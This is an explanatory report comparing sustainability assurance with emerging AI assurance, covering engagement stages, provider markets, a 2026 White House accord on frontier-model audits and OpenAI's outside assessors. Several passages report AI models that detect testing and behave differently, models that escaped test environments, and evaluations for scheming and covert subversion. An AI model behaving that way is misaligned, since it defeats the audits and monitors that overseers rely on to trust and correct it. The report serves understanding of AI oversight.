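# Lessons from sustainability assurance for AI assurance

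## What assurance is, and how the two markets compare

Assurance is a service in which an outside professional examines what an organisation claims about itself, or how it runs part of its operations, and gives a conclusion that other people can rely on. The financial audit is the best-known form. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates its modern history to 1844, when the British Parliament passed a law that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. In the 1990s companies began to buy a similar check for their environmental and social reports, and this grew into sustainability assurance. AI assurance, the outside checking of AI systems and of the companies that build or use them, is much younger, and many of the same firms sell it. How much of the thirty years of experience with sustainability reports applies to AI depends on how similar the providers' work is in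 the two markets.

### The three parties

A single assurance job, called an engagement, has three parties. The company is responsible for whatever is being examined. The assurance provider gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The users, who may be investors, lenders, customers or a regulator, act on that conclusion. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that either the company or the users can hire the provider. When the company hires and pays the provider, the provider still owes the users an honest conclusion. This is why the profession has many rules on independence, meaning freedom from interests and relationships that could bias the provider's judgment or appear to.

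Outside the financial audit, accountants usually do this work under ISAE 3000, an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the provider aims to collect enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support a conclusion that raises users' confidence in the information. Those users must include someone other than the company itself. When a company plans to publish a report and nobody knows in advance who will read it, ICAEW says the provider should take the job only if it can identify a typical user, such as an investor. Otherwise, the provider may be unable to decide whether the benchmarks for the job are suitable.

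### One engagement from start to finish

The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000* (2025), a guide to the board's new standard for sustainability assurance, divides an engagement into acceptance, planning, risk assessment, the response to those risks, the conclusion and the report. An invented example shows what happens at each stage.

Suppose a food manufacturer plans to state in its annual report that it emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. The company calculated this figure from its energy use instead of measuring the emissions directly. Its factories burned 300 million kilowatt-hours of natural gas, which emits about 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, for a total of 60,000 tonnes. They also bought 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which adds 40,000 tonnes.

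The provider and the company start by agreeing on what the engagement will cover. Emissions accountants class the gas as "scope 1" (what the company itself emits) and the electricity as "scope 2" (what its power suppliers emit on its behalf). "Scope 3" is everything else along the chain, from growing the wheat to delivering the biscuits, and for a food company it is usually by far the largest part. Our manufacturer leaves scope 3 out of the engagement, which readers will need to notice when they see the word "assured" next to the emissions table. Before accepting, the provider must also check that it is competent and independent and will have access to the people and records it needs.

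The criteria are the benchmarks against which the provider judges the figure. In this example, they are the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which most companies use to account for their emissions. The rules leave room for choice. If the manufacturer buys certificates from wind farms to match all its electricity, one method in the Protocol puts its scope 2 emissions at zero, while another leaves them at 40,000 tonnes. Each figure is correct under its method, so a conclusion means very little unless it names the criteria.

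Then the provider works out where the figure is most likely to be wrong, and how large an error would matter. An error or omission is a material misstatement if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the information. Suppose the provider sets the threshold at 5 per cent, or 5,000 tonnes. Gas meters are fairly reliable, so an error that large probably has another cause, such as a mix-up of units, an outdated conversion factor or a forgotten site. The manufacturer bought an extra factory in March, so the provider looks there first.

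To gather evidence, the provider compares the company's totals with its suppliers' invoices, redoes the multiplication, traces the conversion factors to their published source, questions the staff who compile the data, and perhaps visits a site. In this case it finds that the new factory burned 35 million kilowatt-hours of gas that were missing from the spreadsheet. The gas accounts for 7,000 tonnes of emissions, which is above the threshold.

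If the manufacturer corrects the figure to 107,000 tonnes, the provider gives a clean conclusion. If the manufacturer refuses, the provider gives a qualified conclusion, which accepts the information except for the stated problem. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) also contains model reports for two worse outcomes. The provider gives an adverse conclusion when the errors are too widespread for an exception to cover, and a disclaimer when it could not get the evidence it needed to reach any conclusion.

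The provider sets this out in a report for users. In limited assurance, the more common and less demanding kind of engagement, a clean conclusion states that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement. Reasonable assurance involves more testing and gives a positive opinion. The report also states that management prepares the figures and remains responsible for them, while the provider is responsible only for its conclusion. One of the IAASB's model reports, for a company that does include scope 3, combines a clean conclusion with a warning that the scope 3 estimates are subject to significant uncertainty and may not be comparable with other companies'. The two are consistent because the provider has concluded that the company followed the criteria and was open about the uncertainty, not that the estimates are precise. A clean report on a figure of 107,000 tonnes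 is also not a judgment on whether that amount is too high.

### Advice, internal audit, certification and evaluation

People in the AI field use "assurance" for several activities that would be separate in the example. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), said that AI assurance has no fixed definition. Mökander finds that people also use "audit" loosely, and that without a shared idea of what an audit is, outsiders can hardly verify the claim that an AI system has had one.

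Advice is the easiest to distinguish from assurance. A consultant who builds the manufacturer's emissions spreadsheet works for the manufacturer and doesn't have to give outsiders a conclusion, and ISAE 3000 expressly excludes consulting from its definition of assurance. Problems arise when one firm does both jobs and checks work it helped produce, which accountants call self-review. Even a "readiness review", a trial run that many clients buy before the real engagement, can lead to self-review. ICAEW advises that the provider may challenge a draft but should not prepare the information or design the controls.

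Internal audit is a check by a company's own staff for its management and board. It can be more thorough than any outside check because the staff know where to look. But users have to rely on the company's own account of it, as they do with the safety tests that AI developers run on their own models.

Certification is closer to assurance. A certifier compares an organisation or a product with a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI), speaking at the same ICAEW conference as Szpruch, said that BSI prefers the term "conformity assessment" and divides it into testing, which is for products, and certification, which is for organisations. Certifiers can themselves be accredited by a body such as the UK Accreditation Service, which checks that they are competent and impartial. Certification has criteria and the same three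 parties as the emissions engagement, but it often lacks the kind of claim a reader might want to rely on. Our manufacturer could hold a certificate for its environmental management system and still publish the wrong tonnage, because the certifier checked only the system.

Model evaluation means measuring what an AI model does, such as how often it gives correct medical answers or whether it can break into a computer network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. It defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process that may use both to assure others. On these definitions, an evaluation supplies evidence, so it is more like the reading on the manufacturer's gas meter than like the provider's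 report. If an evaluator reports only a score of 62 per cent, readers have to work out for themselves whether that is good enough. ISAE 3000 allows "direct" engagements, in which the provider takes the measurements itself instead of starting from the company's, so an outside evaluator could turn a test into assurance by judging the result against stated criteria and reporting a conclusion to users.

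### How sustainability assurance grew

The first outside statements on environmental reports, in the 1990s, were voluntary and took whatever form the company and its provider agreed on. In 1993 the European Union set up a voluntary scheme in which accredited verifiers checked the environmental statements of participating sites. In 2003 the IAASB issued the original ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, and AccountAbility, a London organisation, published a rival standard for sustainability reports. The IAASB added a separate standard for greenhouse gas statements, ISAE 3410, in 2012.

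Some countries introduced legal requirements for assurance before the EU did. France was early, with a 2010 law that led to compulsory outside verification of large companies' social and environmental information. Italy and Spain introduced their own requirements later in the decade. According to the accounting firm MHA, these three countries and the United Kingdom all based their national standards on ISAE 3000. In 2022 the EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which made limited assurance compulsory across the bloc for the companies it covers. The EU has since greatly reduced the number of those companies.

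Sustainability assurance got its own comprehensive international standard only after that directive had made it compulsory in the EU. For most of its history, it had used a general-purpose standard. The IAASB consulted on a draft of the new standard, ISSA 5000, in August 2023 and published the final version in November 2024. It replaces ISAE 3410 and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Providers from any profession may use it if they follow ethical and quality rules as demanding as those for accountants.

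### What is on sale as AI assurance

Mökander divides AI audits into technology-oriented audits, which examine how a system behaves, and process-oriented audits, which examine how the company behind it manages its work. The services on the market in 2026 include both types, and several combine them.

Management-system certificates are the purest example of process-oriented assurance. They are based on ISO 42001, which covers an organisation's whole approach to AI. McGarr called it the most widely used AI standard. It is modelled on older standards in areas such as information security, so certifiers could adopt it quickly. Sensiba, a firm that sells these certificates, says the first American accreditation of a certifier was in September 2024. A certificate shows that a company has policies, assigned responsibilities and a routine for handling AI risks, but it does not measure any particular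 model.

Accountants' established product for reporting on controls is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the controls that a service company, such as a cloud host, uses to protect its customers' data. An EY executive told the Journal of Accountancy that the firm has been adapting its SOC reports and related services to cover AI systems from development to retirement. KPMG expects a coming revision of the criteria underlying SOC 2 reports to account for AI. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has joined with a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), to pair a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. The Journal of Accountancy describes the offering as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

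Bias audits look for differences in how a system treats groups of people. They descend less from accounting than from a type of social-science experiment, also called an audit study. In the best-known one, which Mökander recounts, researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a call back than those with black-sounding names. An auditor can test an algorithm in much the same way, by varying the input and comparing the outputs, or can compare its results across groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru took the second approach in 2018 and showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Academic researchers in this adversarial tradition wanted to expose injustice, whereas a firm that sells bias audits wants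 to serve the company it audits, which is its client. Mökander regards the tension between these motives as unresolved.

Outside evaluations of AI models concentrate on the most capable systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do some of them before release, and specialist non-profits and companies do others. Brundage and colleagues report that the two governments' tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But they also report that access to anything non-public usually depends on a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and that the developer can influence when the tests happen, what they cover and whether anybody publishes the results.

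Audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are still mostly at the planning stage. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its defences against theft and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they have both expertise and a stake in the idea. Developers may seek audits before the methods are ready. Six companies have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the underlying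 agreement does not specify who may do the work or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that would like to be hired, but the agreement does leave both questions open.

Related services extend beyond these five. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* mentions accounting firms that already sell assessments of an AI system's impact and risks, and tests of whether a model meets set performance criteria. Whether a job is assurance or advice depends on who receives the conclusion, and a firm's brochure may not make that clear.

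### Why compare them, and where the comparison fails

Writers on AI ethics have already proposed extending the instruments of sustainability, such as impact assessments, ESG reports and certificates, to harms they found in AI's supply chain, which includes cobalt mines, data-labelling offices and the electricity used to train models. They warned that these instruments were immature or poorly suited to AI, and that a company could score well on one narrow check while doing harm elsewhere. Their work is about which harms should be checked, but the history of sustainability assurance is also relevant to how well a market for checking works when it checks something other than money.

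The main similarity between sustainability assurance and AI assurance is that both depend on engineers' data and judgment, so providers have to bring in people who understand them. A financial auditor, by contrast, can rely on double-entry bookkeeping and on bank statements from third parties. Sustainability and AI assurance also lack settled measures. Two companies can estimate scope 3 emissions by different and equally acceptable methods, and two evaluators can test the same model for the same danger in quite different ways.

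Some of the same firms also sell in both markets. Mökander lists Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC as offering AI auditing or assurance by 2020, and all four are large providers of sustainability assurance. An accountant who gives an assurance conclusion on an AI system will normally work under ISAE 3000, the general standard used for sustainability reports for two decades. Sustainability now has its own standard, but the IAASB is keeping ISAE 3000 for other non-financial subjects. Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who spoke at the ICAEW conference, sees the existing rules on quality, ethics and conflicts of interest as a head start. Mökander is more wary of the analogy with financial audit, because analogies can bring unexamined assumptions from one field into another.

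Some assumptions from sustainability assurance do not carry over to AI. A company's emissions for 2026 do not change after the year ends, but AI systems change so often that, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, whereas a boiler burns the same gas whether or not an inspector is present. There is no agreed unit for measuring safety, as there is for carbon dioxide. Thousands of companies publish assured sustainability reports but only a handful train frontier models, so there will never be comparable statistics on how audits of frontier developers turn out. Many AI engagements also produce no published figure that the company could later correct, which removes one of the few ways to find out afterwards what a provider missed. The evidence for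 an AI engagement can include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, while gas invoices contain little sensitive information. Finally, an error in an emissions table mostly misleads its readers, but a danger that a provider overlooks in an AI model can injure people who did not know the model had been assessed.

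## Who buys assurance and who supplies it

A company usually pays for the assurance of its own claims, although much of the benefit goes to outsiders who rely on the conclusion. The law addresses this in financial audit by requiring companies to buy it. Until recently, most countries did not require sustainability assurance, yet a growing number of large companies bought it. AI assurance is at that earlier stage. Most of its buyers want it because someone they depend on asks for it, or because they see a use for it themselves.

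### Reasons to buy before the law required it

Readers of a sustainability report can't easily tell careful figures from flattering ones. A company with good figures therefore gains by paying an outsider to confirm them, especially if its readers are already suspicious. Roger Simnett, Ann Vanstraelen and Wai Fong Chua tested this idea in 2009 on about 2,100 companies from 31 countries that had published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. Companies with a greater need for credibility were more likely to have bought assurance. That would be true whether they wanted to inform investors or only to look respectable, so the study can't show which motive they had.

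Accounting researchers call a company's wish to look respectable a search for legitimacy. A mining company, for example, needs capital, permits, recruits and the tolerance of its neighbours, and having an outside firm assure its report may help it get all of them.

Fund managers who had promised clients low-carbon portfolios had to add up emissions figures from hundreds of companies, and they preferred figures that someone had checked. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies for investors, gives companies points in its ratings for outside verification of their emissions. A company that mainly wants the points has an incentive to buy the cheapest verification that earns them.

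Some companies also wanted to improve their own data. Emissions figures often start in a spreadsheet kept by a plant manager. Managers who set reduction targets, or tie bonuses to them, want to know about problems such as a missing meter before they announce progress. They may benefit most from the provider's list of errors and weak controls, which outside readers never see.

Whatever its motive, a company that buys assurance voluntarily decides which provider to hire, which figures the provider will examine and whether to repeat the work the next year. The food manufacturer in the earlier example could pay for a check of its factory emissions and leave its accident rate unchecked.

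### How demand grew, and what mandates changed

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the Chartered Institute of Management Accountants (CIMA) publish a yearly count of companies that obtain sustainability assurance. They review the reports of about 1,400 companies in 22 jurisdictions, 100 from each of the six largest economies and 50 from each of the others. According to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), 75 per cent of the companies obtained assurance in 2024, up from 73 per cent in 2023. Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* puts the share in 2019 at 51 per cent.

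Nearly every company in the sample reports something about sustainability, so the latest figure amounts to roughly 1,000 companies with assurance. This measure is generous because it counts a company if a provider examined any part of its disclosures. The sample also includes only very large companies, which have more investors to satisfy and more money to spend than smaller ones.

Most of the growth came before the EU's reporting directive, which first applied to reports covering 2024. National laws in France, Italy and Spain account for some of the earlier demand, and some companies were probably preparing for the directive. The United States had no federal mandate, yet 88 per cent of its largest companies obtained assurance in 2024, well above the figure for the whole sample. Reputation, investors and ratings can evidently create much of the demand among companies of that size, perhaps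 with some help from foreign laws that reach their subsidiaries.

Voluntary demand can also shrink. The American share was 90 per cent in 2023, and the share of large American companies that reported any sustainability information fell from 100 to 95 per cent that year. These changes are small and come from a sample of 100 companies, so they may not be the start of a decline.

According to the study, as Morrison reports it, new requirements in Turkey and India account for much of the worldwide growth between 2023 and 2024. A mandate brings in companies that had decided against buying assurance, including some with poor data and no interest in the result. It also limits existing buyers' choice of what to have assured. India's securities regulator, for example, set a core list of measures that the country's largest listed companies must have assured, so they could no longer choose only their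 best figures.

A mandate makes demand more predictable for providers only while the law stays the same. Firms across Europe hired and trained people for the new directive, then lost many prospective clients in 2026, when the EU cut the number of companies the directive covers.

### Accountants, engineers and certifiers

Accounting firms compete for this work with engineering consultancies, certification bodies and a few specialists. The accountants brought knowledge of evidence, sampling and reporting to outsiders. Bureau Veritas, DNV and SGS, three of the best-known certifiers, had inspected ships, factories and cargo long before anyone published a sustainability report, and their staff understood boilers and meters.

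Neither accounting firms nor other providers have steadily gained share of the worldwide market. Accounting firms had 57 per cent of engagements in 2021, 58 per cent in 2022, 55 per cent in 2023 and 59 per cent in 2024. IFAC presents the latest rise as good news for investors, but all three bodies behind the study represent accountants. The rise may also be weaker evidence of clients' preferences than it seems, because the study counts assurance reports and one company can buy several.

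Accountants' share of assurance reports in the United States rose from 28 to 32 per cent, and Morrison notes that part of the increase came from other providers issuing fewer reports per company. Suppose that five companies each get one report from an accounting firm, and five others each get two from an engineering firm, one on emissions and one on water. Accountants then issue 5 of the 15 reports, or 33 per cent. If the engineers combine emissions and water in a single report, the accountants' share rises to 50 per cent, even though no client has switched providers.

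Even after that rise, the American share is barely half the worldwide one. Accountants have long done most of the work in France, Italy and Germany, and little of it in South Korea. Much of the difference seems to depend on where companies publish the information. Standalone sustainability reports are still the most common kind in the United States and South Korea, and a company can hire any provider to assure one and publish it when it likes. In the United States, the assured information came out an average of 124 days after the auditor's report on the financial statements, the longest gap in any of the jurisdictions. Turkey is an exception. Its companies also favour standalone reports, but accountants' share of the work rose sharply in 2024, the first year of the country's new reporting standards.

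When sustainability information is in the annual report, companies overwhelmingly choose their statutory auditor, the accounting firm legally appointed to audit their financial statements, to assure it. The auditor already knows the company's subsidiaries, systems and staff, has already checked its own independence, and must finish the financial audit by the publication date anyway. It also has to read the rest of the annual report for contradictions with the accounts, so it would notice if the sustainability pages included a factory that was recorded as sold in the accounts. A second firm would have to learn all of this and meet the same deadline. About three-quarters of the companies now put sustainability information in an annual or integrated report, and this change in format is moving work towards auditors.

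The EU's sustainability reporting directive makes the statutory auditor the default assurance provider, partly to keep financial and sustainability information consistent. But its preamble warns that giving auditors this work could concentrate the audit market further, which might threaten their independence and raise fees. The directive therefore lets each member state admit other accounting firms and independent providers outside the profession, as long as they meet equivalent requirements on training, quality and ethics. France opened the work to accredited independent bodies, while Italy kept it for auditors.

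British companies can choose their sustainability assurance provider. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, studied the market in 2024 and 2025 and found that companies generally had a choice in practice. It was concerned about how the market would develop, including that choice might narrow as requirements grew and large companies turned to the biggest audit firms.

A large company can quickly run out of firms to assure its sustainability report. Suppose it will consider only Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. If one of them helped to build its emissions database, that firm can't credibly check the result. A second may be advising the company on a merger and prefer to keep that work because it is more profitable. That leaves the company's own auditor and one competitor. Engineering firms and certifiers add to the choice only if the law allows them to do the work and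 investors accept their reports. A later section examines whether they do the work as well as the accounting firms.

### Who supplies AI assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. It puts the sector's gross value added (roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) at £1.01 billion in 2024. The average company therefore has about 24 employees and a gross value added of about £1.9 million.

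These figures cover much more than firms that give independent conclusions. The government's definition of assurance includes work that developers and users of AI do on their own systems, and the government acknowledges that third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market. It also estimates that only 161 assurance firms are based in the UK. Under the same definition, a count of sustainability assurance providers would include every company whose staff check its own emissions data.

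The government forecasts that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years, and the forecast comes from a department that is promoting the industry. According to the same document, suppliers struggle to find people who combine machine learning with law and governance, and clients may be unwilling to share sensitive information about their systems. Buyers also have trouble judging the quality of the services. The government is paying for some of the supply directly and has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

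The large accounting firms have entered the AI assurance market through their existing clients, which include banks, insurers and manufacturers that use AI. The firms can add AI to the controls reports they already sell. Few of these clients train frontier models. The people who can test whether a frontier model would help with a cyberattack or conceal its intentions work mostly at AI companies, government institutes and a small number of specialist organisations.

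One of these is METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Its position shows how small the pool of experts is. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics consider evaluators, including people at METR, too close to the companies they would police. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that Christiano's appointment came after the investigation had ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers.

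Conflicts of interest from past employment were less of a problem in sustainability assurance. A certifier could hire, for example, a boiler engineer who had never worked for the client or its competitors, because thousands of other employers trained boiler engineers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been close-knit and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are probably true, but the conflict of interest remains.

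Contractors and AI developers themselves could also supply assurance. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations offer a "performance-only view" and don't measure, for example, how often a model writes software with security flaws. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Some observers thought this unlikely because the developers compete so fiercely.

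### Who wants AI assurance

The most visible buyers so far are the developers. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of whether the model could work autonomously for long periods, scheme or deceive, help plan laboratory work, and carry out cyberattacks. These tests supplement the company's own and may improve them, but the developer keeps the same control as a voluntary buyer of sustainability assurance.

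Companies that buy AI products, such as hospitals and banks, want assurance because they usually can't inspect a supplier's model themselves. A supplier with hundreds of customers also can't let each of them carry out its own investigation. One report or certificate that satisfies most purchasing departments saves work on both sides, which is why SOC 2 reports on data security became common in software purchasing. Demand is strong even when no law requires assurance, because a supplier that lacks the document may lose the sale. But purchasing staff may only check that a certificate exists. A supplier then gains little from buying a more thorough one, much like a company that wants assurance for its rating points.

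Insurers are likely to be more demanding, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose ordinary liability policy has such an exclusion may need separate cover, and an insurer can ask for an outside assessment before selling it. The start-up AIUC links insurance for AI agents to its own certificate. Insurers don't yet have a long enough record of claims to learn which assessments predict losses, so for now they may be no better than other buyers at judging whether a certificate is reliable.

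Governments can create demand for assurance by law, as Illinois has with its audit mandate. The White House has instead asked the largest developers to volunteer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies' signatories were chief executives Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

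The signed text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
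2. **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

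Listed companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with accounting controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires their external audit, and other rules determine who may carry it out and how. The accord, by contrast, creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, legislation may make sense later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

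The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the following dates, which Stan took from the White House statement. The statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
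| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside check | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will examine. The auditor could use that month to plan, but it can't properly agree on the scope or price of the engagement until it knows what the client will have built. As Stan points out, the auditor also has no deadline for finishing.

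The auditor's task is also unclear. In September, the outside party was to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a statement in which the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These could be very different jobs. A firm can test controls by examining records and samples once a year, and can report that they worked without judging whether they were strict enough. Monitoring model safety seems to require continuous access and an opinion on the models themselves. Accounting firms have long experience of testing controls, while specialist evaluators are better placed to monitor models.

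The controls are to cover the alignment of models in "critical areas", a phrase that has not been fully defined. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, identifies this as a key open question. Desai objected that it is also unsettled who may act as auditor and what independence requires. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, with no requirement to publish them. Even if the directors learned a great deal, customers and the public would still depend on the company's own account of the result.

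The accord has nevertheless created demand quickly. Six wealthy developers need an outside firm within weeks, and only a few organisations have tested frontier models in depth, so those organisations could in principle insist on good terms. But they depend on the same six developers for access, and a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can look for another evaluator, since the accord sets no minimum terms for either side.

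### The assessors OpenAI has chosen

On 16 November, before the December meeting, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it calls embedded assessments. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. None of the four is an accounting firm. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which vary enough that only some of the work resembles an assurance engagement.

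Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly act against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show it under demanding tests, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

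Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and tell readers what it could not settle. Financial auditors also avoid relying on an employee's word alone, but they can withhold a clean opinion if the client won't supply the evidence.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own tests missed. It will set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. By accountants' definitions,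 Goodfire's work is closer to advice than to assurance. Mowshowitz likewise compares it to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of all four but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic: embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The November agreements give each assessor access only to selected models, records and staff. They may still satisfy the accord, since the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator". The December commitment, however, is to hire an "auditor", and the accord has no definition that settles whether these four organisations qualify.

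## What the provider checks, and against what criteria

Anyone who relies on an assurance report needs to know what the provider examined (the scope) and the criteria it used. For example, the limits on what OpenAI's four assessors may see also limit what their conclusions can cover. In sustainability assurance, companies often chose the scope and sometimes also wrote the criteria.

### A few figures from a long report

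A large company's sustainability report may contain hundreds of figures, from water use to the gender pay gap, and a provider might check only a handful of them. Emissions were a natural choice, because investors asked for them and the provider could test them against the rules in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

Suppose the food manufacturer publishes a 120-page report with "independently assured" on the cover. The provider's statement, on page 117, covers only factory emissions and water use. Neither the company nor the provider has written anything false, but a reader who cares about factory injuries could easily assume that someone had checked the injury figures too.

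The provider's statement may not help its readers much. Brendan O'Dwyer and David Owen analysed statements in leading British and European reports in 2005 and found that providers were reluctant to address their statements to any particular group of readers. Paolo Perego and Ans Kolk found in 2012 that the statements on large multinationals' reports were inconsistent.

The new international standard, ISSA 5000, limits how selective a company can be. An engagement must have a "rational purpose", and according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), it lacks one if the scope leaves out the topics most relevant to users. But a company can have honest reasons for a narrow scope. For example, if it has only just started to collect injury data, it may not yet have a reasonable basis for the figures, and the provider can begin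 with the parts that are ready. The guide advises particular care when the scope is very narrow or changes every year, as in a rolling programme that covers emissions one year and injuries the next.

Under Australia's version of the standard, issued by the national standard-setter, the AUASB, the provider must also turn a job down if it expects limits imposed by the client to prevent it from reaching any conclusion, unless the law requires it to accept. This rule doesn't stop a company from submitting only its best figures, because the provider can reach a conclusion on those. The rational-purpose test does apply, but the provider applying it has an interest in taking the job.

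### How companies and providers agree on the scope

Most sustainability assurance engagements were voluntary (Farooq, 2015), so reporting managers and assurance providers could agree on the scope between themselves. Farooq and de Villiers (2020) interviewed both groups in Australia and New Zealand for *How sustainability assurance engagement scopes are determined*, whereas earlier studies had concentrated on the providers.

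Farooq and de Villiers found that, at the start of a new engagement, providers offered flexible scopes and "pre-assurance", a kind of readiness review. Both sides have reason to like this, since a manager with patchy data avoids an embarrassing result and the provider gains a client who may buy more later.

The study examines two kinds of "capture". In managerial capture, the company's managers steer the assurance to serve their own interests. In professional capture, the assurance providers do so, for example by promoting services they want to sell. Farooq and de Villiers found both kinds before, during and at the end of the process. They also found that assurance seemed to add less value over time, which affected the scope of later engagements and had implications for the providers' independence and the quality of their work. For example, a first engagement might find a dozen errors and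 a fifth almost none, so a manager who valued finding errors might question whether the later work justifies its fee. Interviews in two small markets, Australia and New Zealand, can't show how common these problems are, though the same incentives exist elsewhere.

### What makes criteria suitable

Even with an agreed scope, the choice of criteria can change the result. Say the manufacturer wants to report how much of its wheat is "responsibly sourced". It bought 100,000 tonnes last year: 60,000 from farms with an outside certificate, 20,000 from farms that had signed the company's own code of conduct, and 20,000 on the open market from farms it can't identify. If only certified farms count, the answer is 60 per cent. If a signature is enough, it is 80 per cent. If the company also leaves open-market wheat out of the total because nobody can trace it, the answer is 100 per cent.

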